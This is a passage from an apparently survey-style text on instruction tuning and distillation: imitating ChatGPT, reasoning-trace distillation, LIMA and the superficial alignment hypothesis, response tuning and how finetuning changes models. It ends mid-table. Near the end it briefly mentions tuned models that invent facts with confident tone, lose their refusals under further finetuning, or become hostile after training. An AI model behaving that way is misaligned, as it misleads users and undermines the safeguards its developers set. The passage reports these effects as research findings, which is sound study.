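If these early results were right, anyone with access to a company's model could copy its abilities for a few hundred dollars. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by finetuning the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's outputs. They varied the training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

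Their main dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The requests were varied, with an average BLEU similarity of 8% between each request and the one most similar to it, compared with 61% in a sample of Super-NaturalInstructions.

About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Larger base models got higher ratings, but adding more imitation data soon stopped helping.

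On tests with known answers, however, models trained on ShareGPT-Mix did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, no matter how much data they were trained on. This was true of all three tests used, which were MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. Using a larger base model did raise the scores.

The researchers also tried imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained LLaMA on those alone. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

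| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10% | 15% |
| Natural Questions style | 22% | 27% |

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that narrow imitation is far more feasible than copying everything ChatGPT can do. But the table is weaker evidence about knowledge than it appears, because an answer counts only if it exactly matches a reference. ChatGPT's answers in the narrow dataset were only a few words long, so training on them also taught the expected format. A model trained on conversations may name the right person in a long sentence and get no credit. The researchers attribute the falls in score to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. MMLU provides better evidence that imitation added little knowledge, because the model only has to pick an option after seeing five worked examples, and its scores still did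 not improve.

### Why the raters were misled

ChatGPT and the best imitation model were both asked how actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method, improves on another called REINFORCE. Both answers had an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was wrong throughout. For example, it described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when the standard version has no critic. A reader unfamiliar with the subject would have had little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

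Gudibande and colleagues measured how fast the models learned this style. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same request, which gives a rough upper limit.

| Measure of style | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
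| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The model had fully learned the authoritative tone after 20 million tokens, but its accuracy had not improved even after 150 million. Raters notice structure and confidence at once, but to judge accuracy they have to know the facts or look them up. The researchers had also left programming prompts out of the human evaluation because crowdworkers could not reliably judge them, which removed one kind of question where errors are easy to prove. Using GPT-4 as the judge did not solve the problem, since its ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers'.

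The study concludes that imitation copies style much more readily than ability, and that developers of open models would gain more from better base models. It argues that this is because a small amount of finetuning mostly trains a model to bring out knowledge it already has. Imitating a better-informed teacher may even do harm. The loss rewards the student for stating facts as confidently as the teacher does, whether or not the student knows them, and so may train it to guess.

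"Style" here includes much of what a user wants from an assistant. The base models often failed to follow instructions, whereas the finetuned ones stayed on task. The finetuned models also produced less toxic text, because they had learned from ChatGPT's answers to decline some requests. A model can also learn unwanted behaviour this way. Gudibande and colleagues accept that imitation can replace expensive human demonstrations if the base model is already strong. They also note that they tested only supervised finetuning on data gathered by simple methods.

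### Imitating the working as well as the answer

ChatGPT's outputs in 2023 were mostly finished answers. Later teachers also produced a reasoning trace, a long text in which the model works through a problem before answering, often checking steps and starting again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such teacher, built by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The company first trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for a correct final answer and for using the required format. During this training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer. The released teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had further rounds of finetuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then distilled it into several smaller models and reports that they did better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same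 models.

DeepSeek trained these students only by behaviour cloning, without reinforcement learning. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) did the same with public data. They had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, write 1.2 million answers with traces, and finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on them to make OpenThinker3-7B. The table compares OpenThinker3-7B with DeepSeek's student of the same size, which started from a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, and with a baseline not trained on traces.

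| Test | Baseline | R1-Distill-7B | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 51.3 | 69.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), later problems | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science) | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 |
| Average of 12 tests | 24.0 | 42.9 | 55.3 |

Style alone cannot explain gains this large on problems with checkable answers. Raters did not score the answers, and the researchers held out some tests, including LiveCodeBench's later problems, until they had settled on their method.

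More data also kept improving scores, unlike in the False Promise study. An early student trained on 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 14.3% on AIME 2024, no better than the baseline above. Its successors scored 29.3% with 114,000 examples and 60.7% with a million. The recipe also changed between versions, so the amount of data is not the only cause of the improvement.

Developers had started to remove wrong answers, but that may not be the explanation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the makers of the 17,000-example set, Bespoke-Stratos, checked mathematical answers and ran tests on code before training. However, Guha and colleagues tried numerous answer filters in controlled experiments, and none gave a significant improvement, so they left answer checking out of their final dataset. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may still contain many sound steps, though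 they did not test this idea. Choosing hard questions worked better, as did taking up to 16 answers to each question from the teacher.

### How the two sets of results fit together

The later experiments used different data, base models and tests. A finished answer to a mathematics problem gives the student the result but few of the steps that lead to it. A trace includes those steps, so the student learns to predict each one from the ones before and can then use the same kind of working on new problems. Traces also supply far more text. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses a public collection of about 536,000 examples with 906 million tokens to learn from, or about 1,700 per example. The total is six times that of the largest False Promise dataset.

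The students also started out stronger. The baseline in the table above already solved 70.8% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, so training on traces could build on considerable mathematical ability. This fits the False Promise study's advice to start from a better base model.

The choice of test probably matters most. Natural Questions tests recall of facts, such as who sang a particular song, which someone who never learned them cannot work out. AIME tests mathematical problem solving, where taking more time often helps. Humanity's Last Exam, which asks about specialist subjects across many fields, is the only test in the table on which neither student beat the baseline. Traces in mathematics, code and science are also closer to the narrow imitation that Gudibande and colleagues found workable than to copying a whole assistant. Their finding about broad factual knowledge may well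 still hold, but their wider claim that imitation can do little for problem solving does not. How far the skill extends beyond the subjects in the traces is a separate question.

By 2026 the method was routine. *SoFT* (2026) lists public collections of a million traces each from two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), finetuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 OpenThoughts traces took about 20 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Researchers also rely less on closed models such as ChatGPT. For example, *Compress-Distill* (2026) uses two teachers whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

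### Answers that the student already finds likely

A stronger model is not always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues trained better students on answers from QwQ-32B than on answers from DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on the target tests. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) propose that the best answer depends on the student. Their method, GRAPE, collects several answers to the same instruction from different models. It keeps the answer to which the student assigns the highest probability, then uses it for ordinary finetuning.

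The researchers first tried this on about 80,000 problems in code, mathematics and logic. They had six models write candidate answers, then filtered these for correctness. The table shows each student's average score after training on one of four sets of answers: the dataset's originals, those from the strongest teacher (Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters), three times as many picked at random, or those chosen by GRAPE.

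| Student | Original | Strongest teacher | Three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE did best for all four students. The original-data score for Qwen may be too low, since two of the nine results it is based on are identical to those of the much smaller Llama, which looks like a copying error. The comparison with the strongest teacher does not depend on those figures.

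The advantage was smaller on general instructions. Trained on public answers to 350,000 requests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 with answers selected by GRAPE and 32.8 with answers picked at random. Training on all 1.58 million pairs gave 33.2. Most of GRAPE's gain over random selection came from AlpacaEval, mathematics and programming, while MMLU rose by only 1.4 points. GRAPE also helped when one teacher wrote all the candidate answers, so its benefit does not come only from mixing teachers.

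One likely reason is that cloning makes its largest corrections at tokens the student gave a low probability. If an answer is correct but its wording is very improbable under the student, much of the training goes into changing the student's wording. A correct answer in more probable wording needs smaller changes, which Zhang and colleagues argue preserves more of what the student learned in pretraining.

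Two other results fit this idea. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, possibly because it comes from the same model family as their students, though they did not test that explanation. *TraceForge* (2026) kept the questions and answers fixed and changed only the traces. Students trained on traces in a style familiar to them did better than those trained on the teacher's own traces, by 3.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another.

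Familiar answers are not always good training data. The answers most familiar to a model are its own, and Zhang and colleagues tested these by finetuning a model, having it write solutions, and training a fresh copy of the same base model on them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.4 when trained on these solutions and 36.8 when trained on the original answers. The researchers attribute the lower score to a loss of variety in the solutions. Self-Instruct had succeeded with a model's own outputs, but its main comparison was with GPT-3 before any finetuning, and there too a stronger model's answers worked better. Good demonstrations therefore seem to improve on what the student would usually write while staying close to something it could have written.

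## How much a thousand examples can teach

Adding instruction-output pairs often stopped helping sooner than developers might have expected. When GPT-3 was finetuned on data it had written itself, its improvement almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, and most of PaLM's improvement came from the first few hundred tasks. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how small a dataset could be by finetuning a model on 1,000 pairs, without human comparisons or reinforcement learning. It also proposed an explanation, which researchers still dispute, for why so few pairs might be enough.

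### A thousand chosen pairs

LIMA started as the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. To train it, Zhou and colleagues took 400 pairs from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wrote another 200 pairs themselves.

The researchers wanted varied requests but answers in one consistent style. They kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it had a score of at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, avoided the first person, and did not mention other answers. When they wrote answers themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it, because early experiments suggested that this format helped.

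A thousand pairs can contain a lot of text. LIMA's outputs total roughly 685,000 tokens, more than half of them from wikiHow, whereas the nearly 13,000 demonstrations used to train InstructGPT total about 600,000. LIMA therefore shows that a model can learn from a small number of long, carefully chosen answers, but it doesn't show that a model needs less text than InstructGPT did.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases.

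The comparison with Alpaca is more informative, because the researchers finetuned the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA. Since Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003 and LIMA's mostly from people, this suggests that better answers can make up for having far fewer examples. The comparison doesn't show whether 52,000 answers as good as LIMA's would have worked better than 1,000.

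The researchers also read LIMA's answers to 50 of the prompts. They judged half of the answers excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of these prompts resembled something in the training data, so the researchers put together 20 that did not. Nine of the answers to those 20 were excellent and four failed, but 20 answers are too few to show whether LIMA did worse on unfamiliar requests.

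### Quality, variety and quantity

To find out what made the data effective, Zhou and colleagues finetuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of each finetuned model's answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 training examples each, the model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about 0.5 points higher than the one trained on unfiltered answers. It also scored higher than a model trained on wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples did not improve the score.

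The result on quality is the most convincing of the three because both datasets came from the same websites. The result on variety is less convincing because Stack Exchange and wikiHow also differ in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge. The result on quantity depends on ChatGPT as the grader. The False Promise study found with GPT-4 that a model used as a judge can give high marks for style even when accuracy does not improve, so ChatGPT's grades could have levelled off even if something else was improving.

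A few examples of the right kind could still make a large difference. LIMA's 1,000 training pairs included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed at 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training data and finetuned LLaMA again, the new model failed at one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations could hardly have taught LLaMA how dialogue works, so it probably learned most of that in pretraining.

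### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, finetuning teaches a base model to write as a helpful assistant would.

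If finetuning mostly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough, and LIMA's results match that prediction. But they might also match it because raters notice style more than anything else. A model that had learned only style would then satisfy them, even if further training could have taught it more.

The hypothesis also combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about capabilities, and one could be true without the other. Finetuning might add almost no facts to a model and still teach it to solve problems it could not solve before.

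### Which tokens change after tuning

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence by comparing tuned models with their base models one token at a time. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had trained with both supervised finetuning and RLHF, answered 1,000 requests by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's token.

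The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Many of the remaining tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "sorry". The models mostly agreed on the words that carried an answer's facts. They differed most near the start of an answer and less as it went on. Lin and colleagues found similar results for Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose developers had used only supervised finetuning.

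These percentages understate how much tuning changes a whole answer. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens that the base model would have been unlikely to choose. At the other positions, the base model was continuing the chat model's text. A single "sorry" can turn an answer into a refusal, after which both models may agree on nearly every word. In a calculation, one changed operator can make the result wrong.

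Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from base models without further training. Their prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful assistant and gives three fixed examples, about 1,000 tokens in all. Two of the answers restate the question, list numbered points and end with a friendly summary. The third responds to a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money. It offers comfort, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests alternatives.

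GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The table shows the averages.

| Base model | URIAL prompt | Supervised finetuning only | Supervised finetuning and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 4.33 | 4.46 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 | |
| Llama 2, 70B | 4.74 | | 4.67 |

The two stronger base models did better when prompted with URIAL than their tuned versions did, while the weakest did slightly worse than its tuned versions. Askell and colleagues had also turned base models into assistants, using a prompt several times longer.

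The scores may depend as much on the judges as on the models. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored only 3.18 when prompted with ordinary, plainly written examples, so much of URIAL's advantage seems to come from the style of its examples and its description of the assistant. The scores are also bunched near the top of the scale. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with URIAL averaged only 0.06 points below GPT-4, although Lin and colleagues found that open models were still weak at mathematics and code. They recommend URIAL as a baseline and say that these subjects may still require finetuning.

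Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They prompted base models to give answers that resembled a tuned model's about as closely as two tuned models' answers resembled each other. The prompts included examples and hints about what an answer should cover, so the experiment shows that the base models could write such answers, but not that they would have included the same content without that help.

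### Training on answers without the questions

If a base model already knows how answers relate to requests, finetuning might not need to include the requests. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* by finetuning models on LIMA's outputs with the instructions left blank. This method, which they call response tuning, teaches a model which outputs are likely overall, but not which instruction each one answers.

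The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally put instruction data in OLMo's pretraining text. Each response-tuned model, trained on LIMA's responses without the instructions, was compared with one trained on the complete pairs, so a score of 50% would mean the instructions made no difference. On AlpacaEval, corrected for length, response tuning won 43.3% of comparisons for Llama 2 and 43.7% for OLMo. The untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

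The researchers considered whether some outputs revealed their instructions by repeating them. Just under 10% of LIMA's outputs begin by repeating the instruction, and removing the repetition hardly changed OLMo's result.

Their explanation is that a base model can often tell which answer belongs to a request but gives a still higher probability to text that does not answer it. They tested the first part by checking how often

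$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, "response" is the correct answer to the instruction and "response′" is an answer to some other instruction. The base Llama 2 preferred the correct answer 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

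An example with invented numbers shows how response tuning could then work. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives the recipe a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, an unrelated poem 10⁻⁷⁵ and another request 10⁻⁸. The model is far more likely to write another request than the recipe or the poem. Training on answers in general might make the recipe and the poem both 10⁵⁵ times more probable, raising the recipe to 10⁻⁵ and the poem to 10⁻²⁰. The recipe is now the most probable of the three, although the training never paired a request with an answer.

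An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently tested response tuning on four newer base models, using the outputs of three datasets. Human evaluators compared a response-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with one trained on complete instruction-output pairs, and judged 72% to 82% of the comparisons ties. When they had a preference, they chose the model trained on complete pairs about three times as often as the other. Its answers tended to be in a format better suited to the request, so choosing a format is part of what it learned from the instructions.

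Response-tuned models also learned when to refuse. An and colleagues added as many as 500 refusals to LIMA's outputs. Each refusal explained which safety policy applied, but the training data omitted the request that prompted it. Compared with models trained on complete pairs, the resulting models refused harmful requests almost as often and harmless ones about as often. They had to learn from the wording of the refusals which requests the policy covered.

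Leaving out the instructions may have hurt performance in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the untuned Llama 3.1 scored 55.7%. It scored 51.0% after training on complete Alpaca pairs and 43.6% after training on the outputs alone. That 7.4-point gap between the tuned models is not small, though An and colleagues call them similar across their benchmarks. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the gap was little more than one point.

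### Training on poems alone

Response tuning still shows a model what good answers to many kinds of request look like. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether even that was necessary by finetuning models on a single task. The table shows how often these models won against a model instruction-tuned on LIMA.

| Finetuning data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
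| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model finetuned only on poems could write a biography in prose when asked for one. It kept to the style of its training data mainly when a request resembled that data. But not every kind of finetuning works. Training Llama 2 on chess data, which pairs the players' ratings with a list of moves, did almost nothing to help it follow instructions.

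The researchers then replaced finetuning with three rules they wrote by hand. The first slowly raises the probability of ending the answer, the second penalises repetition, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 words, such as "I" and "should", by fixed amounts. A program multiplies the base model's probabilities by those from the rules and scales the results to sum to one. With the rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as with the poems.

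Such a simple set of rules cannot contain any knowledge of how to follow instructions, so the base model must have already had it. But the standard for success is also low. Hewitt and colleagues regard a win rate above 10% as typical of models that give reasonable answers, yet a model at 24% still loses about three comparisons in four. A model can look much better than a base model just by learning to stop and to avoid repetition, but the rest of the improvement requires examples of good answers.

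### Where more examples keep helping

Most of this evidence comes from people or models judging open-ended answers, but Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested the hypothesis on problems with checkable answers in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They reasoned that if a model already had the capabilities it needed, a few examples should bring it close to its best score. A few examples were enough to teach the style of the answers, but scores on reasoning tasks kept rising with more data.

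Models trained on reasoning models' traces fit this pattern. Their mathematics scores kept rising as researchers trained them on more traces, though the training recipe also changed. *LIMA*'s test of whether more examples help could not have detected such an improvement, because its grader scored answers only on how helpful they seemed.

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the change after pretraining is in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier findings suggested.

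These results are evidence against the claim that tuning teaches only format, but they do not show that it adds much knowledge. A model may already be able to carry out each step of a solution and still need many examples to learn to choose the right steps reliably. This may or may not count as a new capability, because the original hypothesis does not define the term.

### Measuring superficiality by the length of a program

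Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace "knowledge" and "capabilities" with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required score and $P$ a program, whose length is counted in bits. A program that solves school mathematics problems from nothing would presumably be very long, since it would have to understand English and plan a solution. If the program may also use a model's weights, $\theta$, the complexity becomes

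$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the weights. The weights themselves do not count towards its length. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that for many useful tasks $C(T_\delta)$ is high, but $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is low once $\theta$ comes from pretraining.

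No method can calculate the length of the shortest program in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit on that length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. The first contains a prompt, the second contains training examples and finetunes the model on them before answering, and the third contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. Each corresponds to an earlier argument for the hypothesis: URIAL needed only a prompt, LIMA needed few examples, and other researchers had found that finetuning could work by changing few weights.

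The researchers use the model itself to compress the prompts and examples they store. Text with probability $p$ under the model takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the pretraining loss in different units. For example, a translation with a probability of 0.1 takes about 3.3 bits. High-probability examples therefore add few bits to the program.

On GSM8K, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Much longer programs did not raise the score substantially further. Pretraining, by comparison, used terabytes of text.

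Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, but their gains were modest. Finetuning on some of the examples did better at medium lengths, and adapters did better still when the program could be longer. These findings support a more limited version of URIAL's result, in which a prompt brings out much of what a base model can do and finetuning brings out more.

The definition is also consistent with the finding that reasoning improves with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that a short program may be enough for a good score while the highest score requires far more information. They do not say how short the program must be, or how high the score, for an adaptation to count as superficial, so the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree.

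### The result for instruction following

The 151-kilobyte result is for mathematics, but *LIMA* proposed its hypothesis to explain how models learn to follow instructions. On IFEval, which tests instruction following with constraints a program can check, all three models needed slightly more than 10⁷ bits, or about 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores. That is about eight times as much as for mathematics, but still tiny compared with the pretraining data.

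Pretraining was necessary. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored at best 68.5% starting from pretrained weights and 26.6% starting from random ones. The model with random starting weights presumably scored above zero because a model can satisfy some constraints, such as avoiding commas, without understanding them.

IFEval tests only one part of instruction following, the ability to follow explicit constraints such as keeping every word in lower case. A model that can already answer ordinary requests may still need many examples to learn this. The response tuning result is about answering ordinary requests, and the 1.25-megabyte result is mostly about following constraints, so the two do not conflict.

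### What further training adds

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pretrained models with the same models after all of their developers' later training. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of 5 × 10⁶ bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and one of 2.5 × 10⁷ bits on IFEval. For the finished model, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, made little further difference. The necessary program was about 500 times shorter for mathematics and 2,500 times shorter for instruction following.

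The contrast looks even larger for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its pretrained version reached its best GSM8K score only with a 6.2-gigabyte program, which was roughly the size of the whole model and amounted to a new set of weights. A far smaller program would probably suffice, because the compressed training data took up only about 4 megabytes, and a program that stored the data and repeated the finetuning should produce much the same weights.

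The researchers interpret these results to mean that later training makes abilities from pretraining easier to reach. That seems right, but it may not be the whole explanation. SmolLM3's best scores also rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Its developers used 37.5 billion tokens in this later training, about 50,000 times as many as in LIMA's dataset. The data included questions derived from GSM8K's training set and constraints like IFEval's, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect. Olmo 3's later training also included reinforcement learning. We can't tell from these results what a thousand demonstrations would have done.

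### Where tuning acts inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing its results to the next. If tuning were physically superficial, it might change only the last few layers, just before the model chooses a token. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, looked for this pattern in Mistral 7B and in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

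The researchers found the largest changes in the layers near the end of the network. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a measure of similarity between the base and finetuned versions stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When the researchers finetuned models themselves, the weights also changed most in the final layers.

However, the layers that changed most were not the best ones to train. The researchers divided the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 into five groups of layers and trained adapters in different groups, using about the same number of extra weights each time. Training one group near the middle gave a GSM8K score of 37.5%, compared with 28% for training all five groups. Training only the last group worked poorly. Some of what finetuning can usefully change therefore seems to lie in layers well before the model's output.

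The size of this effect is uncertain. The 32-billion-parameter model's best result was only 32%, lower than the much smaller model's, so the test probably did not measure the models' full ability. In another experiment, the researchers swapped groups of layers between base and finetuned models. The 13-billion-parameter model's MMLU score changed by between −0.002 and +0.003, or at most three questions in a thousand, which is too little to support a conclusion.

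Chopra (2026) argues in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* that a high overall similarity between a model's activity before and after finetuning can hide changes. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into many features, some of them interpretable. After a small Gemma model was finetuned on an inference task, activity in a late layer had a similarity of 0.96 to the original, but the features had a similarity of only 0.557.

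This is weak evidence about instruction tuning. The model had 1 billion parameters and was already instruction-tuned, so Chopra was measuring the effect of further training. Sparse autoencoders can also become less accurate after a model changes, which could explain some of the difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues first tried to study the hypothesis with sparse autoencoders, but abandoned them when autoencoders trained on the same model produced very different features.

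### Whether superficial means easily undone

Pretraining supplies most of the information a model needs for many tasks, so a small amount of tuning is enough for a good score, though often not for the best one. The evidence for this is strongest for ordinary requests, since base models can already match answers to questions and often need little more than tuning that makes them more likely to answer. This claim is weaker than the original hypothesis. If that hypothesis means that tuning teaches only format, it is too strong, because more examples continue to improve reasoning after the style has stopped changing.

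Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program, which is a measure of how much information a change requires, but not the work of finding it. A developer's finetuning may therefore be hard to undo even if the program that undoes it is short. A six-digit combination contains only about 20 bits, yet someone who doesn't know it may have to try up to a million numbers.

The amount of information needed to teach a behaviour also does not determine how long the behaviour will last. Models can lose their refusals during further finetuning, but that alone does not show whether they lose them because refusals were easy to teach. Researchers could test this by teaching a model behaviours that require different amounts of information, giving it the same further training each time, and measuring how quickly each behaviour disappears. Zhao and colleagues, and Chopra, measured where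 finetuning changes a model, but not how well those changes survive later training.

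## Lessons the demonstrations were not meant to teach

A demonstration trains a model to write a particular output after a particular request, regardless of why its author chose that output. Many rules can fit the same demonstrations, and the model may learn one nobody intended. For example, FLAN translated a question into Danish instead of answering it in Danish. Researchers have since found more serious cases, in which models invent facts, stop refusing harmful requests, or become hostile after training on data with no mention of hostility.

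### Facts the labeller knew and the model did not

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that behaviour cloning can teach a model to make things up. According to The Decoder, he thinks of finetuning as teaching a model what to do with the facts it already has. If a demonstration gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars, a model that learned this fact in pretraining learns to give answers it knows. Suppose another demonstration correctly gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, but the pretraining text never mentioned that film. The model has no knowledge that leads from the question to the answer, so it can only learn to produce a film title when it doesn't know one.

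Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) makes a more general version of the argument. People act on information that the model doesn't have, so a model that imitates them has to guess the missing information and then act as confidently as if it had observed it.

An invented example shows why minimising the loss can teach a model to guess. Labellers look up the birthplaces of 100 obscure people, of whom 40 were born in London, 30 in Leeds and 30 in York. If the model can't tell these people apart, its average loss is lowest when it gives the three cities probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. That leaves a probability of zero for "I don't know", which no labeller wrote. A model that samples from these probabilities names the right city 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) and otherwise names a wrong one in the labellers' confident tone.

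Labellers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the model has already learned. Schulman expected the same problem in models trained on a larger model's answers, such as Alpaca.

### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of such demonstrations on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They used short factual questions from a public dataset, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To measure the model's existing knowledge, they put each question into ten different few-shot prompts. For each prompt they recorded the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, giving 170 answers per question.

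| Category | Answers before finetuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most probable answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only some sampled answers are right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

The researchers then finetuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different proportions of unknown facts. They compared the version that did best on separate development questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with the version after 50 passes, when the model had learned every example. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly after training on data from a single category.

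| Training data | All questions, best version | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, best version | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
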